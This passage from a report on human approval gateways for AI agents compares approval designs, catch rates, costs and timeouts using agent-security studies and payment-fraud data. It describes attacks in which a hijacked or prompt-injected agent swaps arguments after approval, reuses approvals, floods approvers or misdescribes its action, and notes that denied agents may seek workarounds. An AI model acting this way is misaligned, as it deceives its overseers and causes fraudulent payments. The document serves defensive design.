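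Anthropic's test suggests that real approvers could start out much worse than the simulated ones. If a fresh approver catches only 17% of harmful requests, and each attack needs one approval, asking about everything would reduce the 0.62 to about 0.62 × 0.83 = 0.51, a benefit of 11 points instead of 27. With the 59.6% that Yan measured, the same calculation gives 0.25. So the approver's catch rate affects the outcome far more than the choice between the two policies does.

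### An experiment that could settle the matter

No study has yet varied the number of requests, the content of the screen and the approver's experience together, so each side can attribute the other's numbers to a difference in the setting. An experiment with finance clerks in their normal jobs could vary all three.

1. The researchers assign 60 clerks at random to receive 4, 40 or 200 approval requests a day, and to see either the agent's description or the exact action with its supporting records. This makes six groups.
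2. About once a week, the gateway plants a bad request, such as a changed account number that doesn't match the contract. The gateway blocks it whatever the clerk answers.
3. The researchers record how many planted requests each clerk refuses, and how many genuine ones.
4. A further set of clerks joins only in the last week and handles the same requests as the others do that week.

Comparing newcomers with experienced clerks makes it possible to separate habit from difficulty. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) divides a decision aid's effect at a given time into an immediate effect and one due to habituation. If clerks who have answered thousands of requests miss a changed account number that newcomers catch on the same screen, habituation is the likely cause. If both groups miss it, the request was probably too hard to judge.

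Telling a 60% catch rate from a 40% one takes about 95 planted requests per group, under the usual statistical conventions. Six groups need about 570, which 60 clerks would receive in ten weeks. The researchers should plan for more, because one clerk's answers tend to resemble each other. Planting requests less often would be closer to real conditions but would take much longer. The clerks would also have to know that tests sometimes occur, which may make them more careful. That isn't entirely a defect, since a company could get the same benefit by planting bad requests permanently.

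If clerks refuse most planted requests in every group while approving 97% of all requests, the high approval rate is no cause for concern. If the catch rate falls as the number of daily requests rises, tiers and limits address the right problem. If the catch rate depends mainly on the confirmation screen, cutting daily requests from 40 to 4 reduces the clerk's work but doesn't make payments much safer.

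A product with many users could run a smaller version sooner. Anthropic's test already replaced one prompt in each session. The test would also need to randomize how many prompts come before the dangerous one and show half the testers a plain-language description of what the command does.

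## Does the protection come from a separate device or from an exact display?

A gateway such as ASU combines effect binding, a trusted display and a separate device, three protections that a company could also adopt individually. Experiments by Kodathala and colleagues suggest that binding and the display contribute more than the separate device, though sellers often make the phone sound like the main protection by describing approval as the agent version of two-factor sign-in.

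### How the experiments separated the three

Kodathala and colleagues built nine approval designs into one gateway. Each baseline lacks a particular property, so comparing it with a design that has that property shows what the property contributes.

| Design | Binds the approval to the action | Shows the exact action | Uses a separate device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a whole session on a phone | No | No | Yes |
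| Phone approval with the agent's description | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exact display on the agent's own computer | Yes | Yes | No |
| ASU | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first set of tests, a fully hijacked agent tried 28 variants of scripted attacks over 27,108 trials while the user's own task was harmless. An attack counted as successful only if the harmful action appeared in a simulated ledger, regardless of what the agent reported. The second set used AgentDojo and paired harmless user tasks with injected ones. Its 609 pairs included only 26 different injected tasks, so the results are less certain than they would be with 609 independent pairs.

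Software played the approver in both sets. Three of these simulated approvers are important for the results:

- The exact approver compares the whole screen with the request that the task implies. No person is this thorough, so it gives an upper bound.
- The attentive approver reads the main fields and misses differences at assumed rates, such as 5% for a plainly different web domain.
- The trusting approver decides from the agent's words whenever the screen includes any.

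The results therefore show how the designs compare if approvers behave in these ways, but not how often a real clerk would be fooled.

### Binding stops changes after approval

Four of the scripted attacks begin after approval. The agent changes the arguments, reuses an approval, extends a standing grant to a new recipient, or replaces a file link so that the approved name leads to a different file. All four succeeded in every trial when the approver had approved only a session, and none succeeded against ASU.

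Using a phone made no difference against these attacks. Session approval on a phone failed every time, and a one-time code did no better against swapped arguments or a replaced link.

These results follow almost directly from the designs, so the number of trials adds little evidence. If the gateway runs only the stored action, the agent can't substitute another. Irshad and colleagues found the same in a web browser, where one test used a page that showed the right payee during approval and changed it on submission. The attack succeeded when the confirmation relied on the page's label and failed when the browser compared the outgoing payee with the approved one.

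Binding is also fairly easy to build, and Kodathala and colleagues' audit shows which agent toolkits provide it by default. They ran a test program against nine toolkits, replacing the model with a stand-in so that the model's behaviour couldn't affect the result, and read the code of a tenth, OpenClaw. They could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. One toolkit, smolagents, has no approval feature.

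| Mechanism | Can someone change the action after approval? | Can one approval run twice after a rollback? | Does it limit waiting requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No | Yes | No |
| AutoGen, approval for running code | No | No | Not tested |
| Model Context Protocol, Python software | No | Not applicable | No |
| Google ADK | Only by writing to the saved session | Yes | No |
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | No |
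| Agno | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pydantic AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrewAI, check before each tool call | Yes, through a later check (minor) | No | Not tested |

AutoGen's general mechanism for asking a person for input also had no limit on requests. None of the seven mechanisms tested for flooding resisted it. In five of them, a single turn by the model left 20 requests waiting.

None of the ten toolkits produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. They generally store an approval as an unsigned flag in the run's state, so a company that had to prove who approved a bank change would have only its own database entry. This finding comes from reading the code and documentation, not from testing.

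Updating the software doesn't always help. An earlier report described how approved actions could be swapped in Agno up to version 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues reproduced the problem in 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the newest version they tested.

The researchers wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor but didn't run them, so the audit's results apply mainly to companies that build their own agents.

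### An exact display helps when the agent lies

The Model Context Protocol's software passed the binding test, but it produced identical requests for payments of 10 and 10,000. Binding made sure that the approved payment ran, but the approver couldn't tell which payment they were approving.

Kodathala and colleagues tested this weakness by having the agent request the injected action while claiming to carry out the user's next step. The table gives the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded. The first column of results is the same for the exact and the trusting approver.

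| Type of task | Agent's description only | Exact display, exact approver | Exact display with the agent's explanation, trusting approver | Exact display without the explanation, trusting approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Travel | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Banking | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Workplace chat | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| All | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

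The exact display cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.54 to 0.03 for an approver who used it. The remaining successes all came from actions the policy allowed without asking for approval, such as fetching a web page. The display helped an approver who believed the agent's words only after the gateway removed those words from the screen.

A partly exact display gives weaker protection. One of the nine designs showed only the payee and the amount, the details European payment law requires for remote payments. With honest descriptions and the attentive approver, 20% of attacks got past this design, compared with 6% for the full display.

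Irshad and colleagues also tested the display without a second device. Their benchmark has 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Across several models, attacks succeeded in 78% of trials with no confirmation, 72% with a summary taken from the page's own label, and 0% with a card that the browser built from the real action. The 0% depends on a simulated user who refuses every request the card marks as high-risk. The card therefore marked the attacks correctly, but a hurried person might ignore the mark.

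The improvement was smaller when people made the decisions. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, adding the exact arguments to a short description cut volunteers' wrong approvals by only about a fifth and raised their correct answers to questions about the request from 57.1% to 67.9%. One reason is that two-thirds of the harmful requests looked harmless on their own, because the harm came from an earlier step. ASU's display would have shown those requests accurately, but many approvers would still have allowed them.

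### Whether the agent's explanation belongs on the screen

If seeing the exact action isn't enough for the approver to judge it, they need some context, and the agent is the easiest source of it. AWS wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning and calls it a mistake to show them only the proposed action. OWASP's guides give conflicting advice on AI-written explanations.

The results for the trusting approver are one reason to leave out the agent's explanation. Another is AWS's warning about sorting requests with a model that has read untrusted content, because an invoice containing malicious instructions could influence the agent's explanation as easily as a risk score.

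Including the agent's explanation may also help. Suppose the agent has to choose between the two suppliers called Müller and writes that it picked one because the order number matched. The clerk could check that claim and catch an honest mistake that the payment details alone wouldn't reveal. When Kodathala and colleagues tested language models as approvers, removing the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model.

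People probably would not read it as carefully. ASU's "untrusted" label helps only if approvers notice and heed it. In *Are You Sure?*, only 24% of participants who received a static security notice at the start noticed it, and 8.6% sensed that something was wrong. When an alert interrupted participants' work, still only 25.0% sensed that something was wrong.

The context can come from another source. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and never reads its account of them. It works in three steps:

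1. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor notes every source the agent drew on as a possible origin. This may list too many origins, but it avoids losing a sensitive one.
2. When the agent asks to send the file, the monitor follows these links back and works out what the recipient would get.
3. The screen states that effect in one sentence, such as that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, and the approver can open the recorded events behind it.

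In scripted tests, the monitor caught 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alerts on 120 harmless requests. For violations that build up over several steps, its detection rate fell from 86.2% with full records to 63.8% when some were missing. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead approvers too, and they haven't yet tested whether people would notice one.

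This gives reviewers most of the context that AWS wants, without relying on the agent's honesty. For a bank change, the invoice company's gateway could show from its own log that the new account number first appeared in an email received that morning. If the company also wants the agent's reasons, it can let the agent name a supporting document, such as a contract, and have the gateway fetch it so that the clerk reads the original instead of the agent's summary.

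### What the second device adds

The exact display on the agent's own computer matched ASU in 137 of the 140 combinations of attack and approver that Kodathala and colleagues compared, and in every AgentDojo result. The other three combinations all involved standing grants, which ASU offered and the computer-based version didn't, so the phone itself made no difference.

The tests could not have shown an advantage for the phone, because in every trial the attacker controlled the agent but never the screen of the computer it ran on. The confirmation window on that computer was therefore always accurate, and an accurate window on a computer protects as well as one on a phone. A difference would appear only if the attacker could redraw the window or press its button, and then the computer-based version would fail by design. The tests by Irshad and colleagues have the same limitation.

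The case for the phone therefore rests on reasoning about attackers and on the formal proofs. Both support two benefits: safety if the agent takes over the clerk's computer, and a signature that outsiders can check. A key stored on the agent's computer could also produce a signature, but anyone who controlled that computer might be able to sign with it.

A rough calculation shows when the first benefit is worth having. Suppose the phone takes the clerk 30 seconds longer, which costs €0.33 at €40 an hour. If an attacker controls the computer, every forged approval succeeds without a phone, while with one the request still reaches the clerk, who catches 60%. With *h* as the chance that a request comes from such a takeover, the phone pays for itself when

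*h* × *L* × 0.6 > €0.33

*h* needs to exceed about 1 in 90,000 for the €50,000 bank change, about 1 in 15,000 for the €8,400 payment, and about 1 in 540 for a €300 payment. The company could reasonably use the phone for bank changes and large payments and show smaller requests on the computer.

The phone might also change how carefully people read requests. It interrupts the clerk's other work, which could help, but its small screen could make a long request harder to check. Kodathala and colleagues leave this question to a study with real users.

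### What payment fraud adds

Payment systems have used all three protections for years, on a far larger scale than any agent has. European strong authentication requires two independent proofs of identity from the payer, plus dynamic linking for remote payments. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, covers fraud with and without strong authentication.

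| Payments in 2024 | Fraud pattern |
|---|---|
| Cards, within the European Economic Area | Fraud rate twice as high without strong authentication |
| Cards, other side outside the area | Fraud rate three times as high without it, by value |
| Credit transfers | Fraud rate higher with strong authentication |
| Credit transfers, by type of fraud | 74% of the value came from manipulating the payer, up from 65% in 2023 |

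The card figures suggest that the whole package works, but they aren't from a controlled trial. Banks may skip the check for small or low-risk payments, which should make unchecked payments look safer than they are. But thieves with stolen card details look for payments that need no check, so part of the gap may be fraud that moved from checked payments to unchecked ones. Credit transfers show the reverse pattern for a similar reason. The EBA and ECB note that banks usually exempt transfers that don't attract criminals, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

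None of these figures separates the effect of the device from that of the display, because strong authentication supplies both. The breakdown by type of fraud is more informative. Criminals who altered a transfer that the payer had already ordered accounted for only about 1% to 2% of credit-transfer fraud by value. That fits with binding being effective, although such attacks may also be harder to carry out than deceiving the payer. Most of the loss came from people criminals had persuaded to pay, and neither a second device nor an accurate payee name stops someone who believes the payee is genuine. In announcing the report, the EBA (2025) called strong authentication effective against the fraud it was designed for and said that manipulation of payers needs new measures.

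A signed record also has a drawback. If a signature proves that the clerk approved a payment, it could help a software supplier or a bank argue that the invoice company should bear the loss. Customers bore about 85% of credit-transfer fraud losses in 2024, against 38% for cards, and the EBA and ECB suggest that liability rules may explain part of the difference.

Fraud statistics record how the criminal got the money, not whether customers would notice a changed payee on the confirmation screen. The nearest evidence comes from a study by Hossain and colleagues, which included requests whose harm was visible in the action itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. Volunteers wrongly approved 10 of 40 such requests (25%) when they had the full log and 7 of 40 (17.5%) when the screen showed the effect. Both rates are close to the 20% that Kodathala and colleagues assumed for a subtly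 changed email address. A busy clerk who rarely sees a harmful request might do worse.

An exact display can reduce this problem if the gateway shows the old and new account numbers side by side and marks the digits that differ. The clerk then doesn't have to remember the old number or look it up, and only has to find out why the account changed. If the company has never paid the supplier, the gateway has no old number to show, and the clerk should phone the supplier before approving.

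## What the patterns cost in time and blocked work

Phoning a supplier takes the clerk several minutes and delays the payment until someone answers. Other protections also take time or block legitimate work.

| Pattern | Main cost | Example at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about everything | Reading time, and people switching the control off | The clerk answers 400 requests a day |
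| Tiers | Upkeep of the rules | A new kind of action lands on the clerk until someone writes a rule for it |
| Digests | Late discovery | A wrong due date stands until the clerk reads the list |
| Caps and lockouts | Blocked work | Three refusals stop the rest of the day's payments |
| Separate device | Failed confirmations and lost phones | The clerk leaves the phone at home |
| Dual approval | Waiting | The manager is on a plane |
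| Sandboxes and spending limits | Configuration, and good actions refused | The cap stops the €8,400 payment |
| Automated reviewer | Good actions refused | The agent tries another route or gives up |

### A day with and without tiers

If the clerk spends 15 seconds on each of the company's 400 daily actions, which is only enough for a glance, approval takes 100 minutes a day. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers took a median of 23.4 seconds when the screen showed the exact arguments and 38.6 seconds when it also showed a full log. At 38.6 seconds each, the 400 requests would take more than four hours.

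The tiers in this comparison are cautious ones, in which the clerk sees all nine payments and not only those above €3,333.

| Work | Minutes when the clerk approves everything | Minutes with tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 360 reads | 90 | 0 |
| 30 record edits | 7.5 | 3, for one daily digest |
| 9 payments | 2.25 | 9, at one minute each |
| 1 change of bank details | 0.25 | 6, for two people at three minutes each |
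| Total | 100 | 18 |

The 82 minutes saved are worth about €55 at €40 an hour, but the company loses the chance to stop a wrong edit before it happens and to notice a suspicious read. Losing the check on edits matters little, since by the earlier estimate asking about all 30 would save about €0.90 a day.

The reads are harder to dismiss. Suppose an export of every supplier record would cost the company €20,000. Having a clerk glance at 360 reads a day costs €60. If the clerk catches 60% of such exports, the checks save more than they cost only if someone attempts one more than once every 200 working days. If the clerk catches 5%, the attempts would have to come about every 17 working days. A rule that holds any unusually large read for approval gives better protection and takes no time on a normal day.

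The tiers also move time to where it is useful. Each payment gets a minute instead of 15 seconds, and the bank change gets six minutes.

The 18 minutes exclude the time spent sorting out good payments that the clerk refuses by mistake. Hossain's volunteers refused between 8.3% and 14.2% of harmless requests, depending on the screen. At those rates the clerk would wrongly refuse about one payment a day, and if each took ten minutes to sort out, the mistakes would take as much time as the approvals. The true rate is probably lower, because half the requests in that experiment were harmful.

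### Measured costs

In the ASU tests, Kodathala and colleagues counted an average of 0.75 confirmation requests per harmless task, ranging from 0.3 to 1.6 across the four groups of tasks. All 97 tasks finished. The gateway took only about 3.5 milliseconds to hold a call and 3.4 to check an approval. But the simulated approvers were always available and answered at once, so the tests measured interruptions but not the delay from waiting for a person.

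Reducing the number of confirmation requests saves proportionally less time. In one group of Yan's study, a model decided 8 of 18 actions itself and sent the other 10 to the participant. This cut requests by 44%, but the average total time spent on them fell by only 16%, from 142 to 120 seconds, because each remaining request took about 12 seconds instead of 8. These participants' agents completed 96.9% of the required actions, compared with 94.1% when people were asked to approve every action.

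Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users of Claude Code's auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Users chose the mode themselves, so busier developers may have adopted it first, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their value. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. But Anthropic also calls sandboxes high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

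Online card payments provide more data on how an extra check affects honest users. Shops use a system called 3-D Secure to ask the buyer's bank to verify the buyer. EMA (2022), a trade body for electronic-money firms, cites card-scheme data from the first half of 2021, soon after Europe's rules took full effect for cards. About 22% of card payments in browsers and up to 53% of those in apps failed at the extra step.

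Results have improved, but failures are still common. Sweeney's *3-D Secure findings highlight missed opportunities for online merchants* reports an average success rate of 79% across 37 countries. Broadcom's *Arcot 2026 Payments Report* (2026) shows that buyers passed 79.5% of the extra checks in February 2026. Banks requested a check for 39.1% of payments, so about eight payments in a hundred failed at that point. Some of those payments were fraudulent, so the loss of honest sales is smaller.

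*The conversion paradox*, by Batra and Blujdea, uses data from the payment company Stripe to argue that the quality of a check matters more than how often buyers face one. French banks request checks about twice as often as banks elsewhere in the European Economic Area, yet French buyers still complete a high share of purchases. In the UK, buyers answer more than 75% of checks in their bank's app. Japan reached 93% after making authentication mandatory in 2025, although 60% of payments there went through without an extra step. Stripe sells authentication services, and its comparison can't separate the effect of good design from that of buyers' familiarity with the checks. Either explanation favours putting agent approvals in an app that people already use.

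Speed also depends on the confirmation method. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* reports that a passkey sign-in takes 8.5 seconds and succeeds 93% of the time, compared with 31.2 seconds and 63% for other methods. The alliance promotes passkeys, and its figures are for signing in, which is simpler than judging a payment. At 8.5 seconds each, the 11 signatures in the worked day, one for each payment and two for the bank change, would add about a minute and a half.

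When approval requests become too burdensome, people switch the control off. Anthropic describes how permission fatigue was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto towards bypassing the checks entirely. Some people still want to be asked. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22.4% of the software practitioners surveyed refused blanket permission and wanted to decide each time, while one participant described being unable to go through all the requests. If the invoice company's clerk turns approval off, the expected loss on a bank change rises from €20 to €50, so a moderate policy that stays on for years protects more than a strict one that is turned off after a month.

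### When nobody answers

An unread request takes none of the approver's time, but it can hold up work for hours. Dual approval lengthens the wait. If each approver takes 20 minutes on average to answer, and their delays are independent and exponentially distributed, the later answer arrives after 30 minutes on average.

AWS considers it a design mistake to send an approval request without a time limit or an escalation path, because the agent can stall indefinitely. Its workflow service, Step Functions, handles an absent approver in four steps.

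1. The workflow reaches the action, creates a token that identifies the pending decision, and pauses.
2. An approval application receives the token and shows the decision to the reviewer. The application holds the credentials for answering, so the reviewer never handles them.
3. The application returns the token with a yes or a no, and the workflow continues or stops.
4. If the time limit passes first, the workflow escalates the request or blocks the action.

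Many products have no such limit. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) examines the programs that run agents and reports that four of the five whose behaviour was visible wait forever. Joshi objects to a timeout that refuses, because the software then answers for the person, and suggests a single reminder instead. For the invoice company, a time limit is still better, provided that the agent learns the real reason for the refusal. Joshi recommends that every refusal name its source and state that the action did not run, since an agent told only "denied" may retry or look for a workaround. The gateway should also leave expired requests out of its count of refusals, or an approver's absence could trigger a lockout.

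The company should block a payment when nobody answers the approval request, even though paying is sometimes cheaper on average. Blocking the €8,400 payment past noon loses the €168 discount, while letting it run unapproved risks an average of only 0.001 × €8,400 = €8.40. But blocking becomes cheaper once more than 2% of unanswered requests are bad (€168 ÷ €8,400). If only ten payments a year go unanswered, a single attack timed for an empty office makes the share 10%. The company could protect the discount by passing the request to a deputy at half past ten, and could also issue a standing grant that fixes the supplier's account.

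### Agents that work while their owner sleeps

If a coding agent needs permission at 1 a.m. and stops until its owner checks at 8 a.m., it loses seven hours. AWS warns that its agent service ends a session after 15 minutes without a response to health checks, so the wait has to run in the background.

Joshi marks each stretch of work as watched or unwatched, depending on whether a person started it. An unwatched agent gets an immediate refusal for anything that would need approval, along with a message that nobody is there to give it. This prevents a scheduled job from running on the authority of a person who left hours ago. But the owner must write the rules for overnight work in advance, and jobs that rely on asking for approval will fail.

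*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that keeps the request open instead. The program saves the call with its arguments and gives the agent an identifier for the pending approval. The agent continues with other tasks and receives a notice when the answer arrives. If the call is approved, the program runs it as saved. This design is better for the invoice company because one payment awaiting approval need not stop the other eight.

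A pending request can interfere with other work. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a transfer that waits for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competing for the same funds try to proceed. Holding everything preserves the approval but stops the unrelated transfers. Letting the others proceed and rechecking the funds after approval avoids that delay, but the competing transfer may already have used the money, making the approval worthless. The study favours reserving the funds in such cases. If the budget for paper is €10,000 and an €8,400 order awaits approval, the gateway sets that sum aside and refuses a second paper order for €2,000, while all other payments go ahead.

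One person may also have several agents waiting for answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search for missing information, ask a shared human, or do other work while they wait. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the answer may arrive while it is busy. If it finds the information itself, it withdraws its question. The paper's policy also weighs how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules.

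The result only partly applies here, because an agent can look up a missing fact itself but needs someone else to grant permission. The useful lessons are to send requests before the work depends on the answers, and to show the clerk the request whose delay would do the most harm.

Requests and approvals need different lifetimes. A request sent at one in the morning should stay open until the owner wakes, but the approval should expire soon after the owner gives it. Before showing the old request, the gateway should check that the invoice is still unpaid.

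### Approvers without a phone

Some approvers have no smartphone, some can't use one at work, and some can't read a small screen. *Payment services framework* (2025), a briefing on the EU's reform of payment law, lists accessibility among the subjects of the reform's rules on customer authentication. The company could offer these approvers a hardware key that stores a passkey, to use with a trusted screen on a computer the agent can't reach.

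For accessibility, a screen reader should speak the payee, amount and changed digits first, and it must read the same fields that the signature covers. Users should be able to enter a PIN when a fingerprint doesn't work. Time limits should be hours long, because under a limit of a minute or two, reading slowly would count as refusing.

Losing a phone stops approvals and creates an opening for an attacker, so the company should prepare a procedure:

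1. The clerk reports the loss to a named person, who disables the phone's key at the gateway and cancels the clerk's pending requests and standing grants. The gateway keeps the old public key only for checking past receipts.
2. A deputy answers new requests, under the same rules as for an absent approver.
3. Someone checks the clerk's identity in person and hands over a one-time link for registering the new phone.

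Registering a spare key in advance and locking it in a safe avoids most of the delay. Some phones copy passkeys to their owner's other devices, which makes recovery easy but can put the key on the computer where the agent runs, so the company should turn off copying for approval keys.

### The mix for a shopper, a developer and a bank

A consumer's shopping agent makes a few purchases a week, and its user is the only available approver. Confirming on a phone that shows the shop, the items and the total takes seconds, so the agent can ask for confirmation of every purchase at first. A monthly spending cap protects against a careless tap. Requiring a second person's approval would mostly lead to abandoned purchases. If the user doesn't answer, the agent should leave the basket unpaid. After several orders from one shop, the app could offer a standing approval for that shop, with a limit.

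A coding agent runs hundreds of commands, and developers can reverse most of their effects, so the sandbox and automated reviewer should handle most commands. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a mix of automatic permission and human approval for scientists who use coding agents on shared computers. The agent reads freely and edits files inside the project without asking. Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory always needs approval, because a changed settings file could loosen the agent's own permissions. Submitting a job to the shared computers also needs approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. A company could likewise always require approval for changes to live systems and schedule those approvals for the morning.

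A bank can afford the most expensive mix for large transfers: two approvers, separate devices, signed receipts, and deputies on duty whenever the agent works. It also has to show that the approvals are real. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the bank's policy states. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often approvers edit or reject a proposal, and testing approvers with planted errors. For agents that act alone until they need help, the bank should record how long a person takes to acknowledge the call and to take competent control, and log what the agent does in the meantime.
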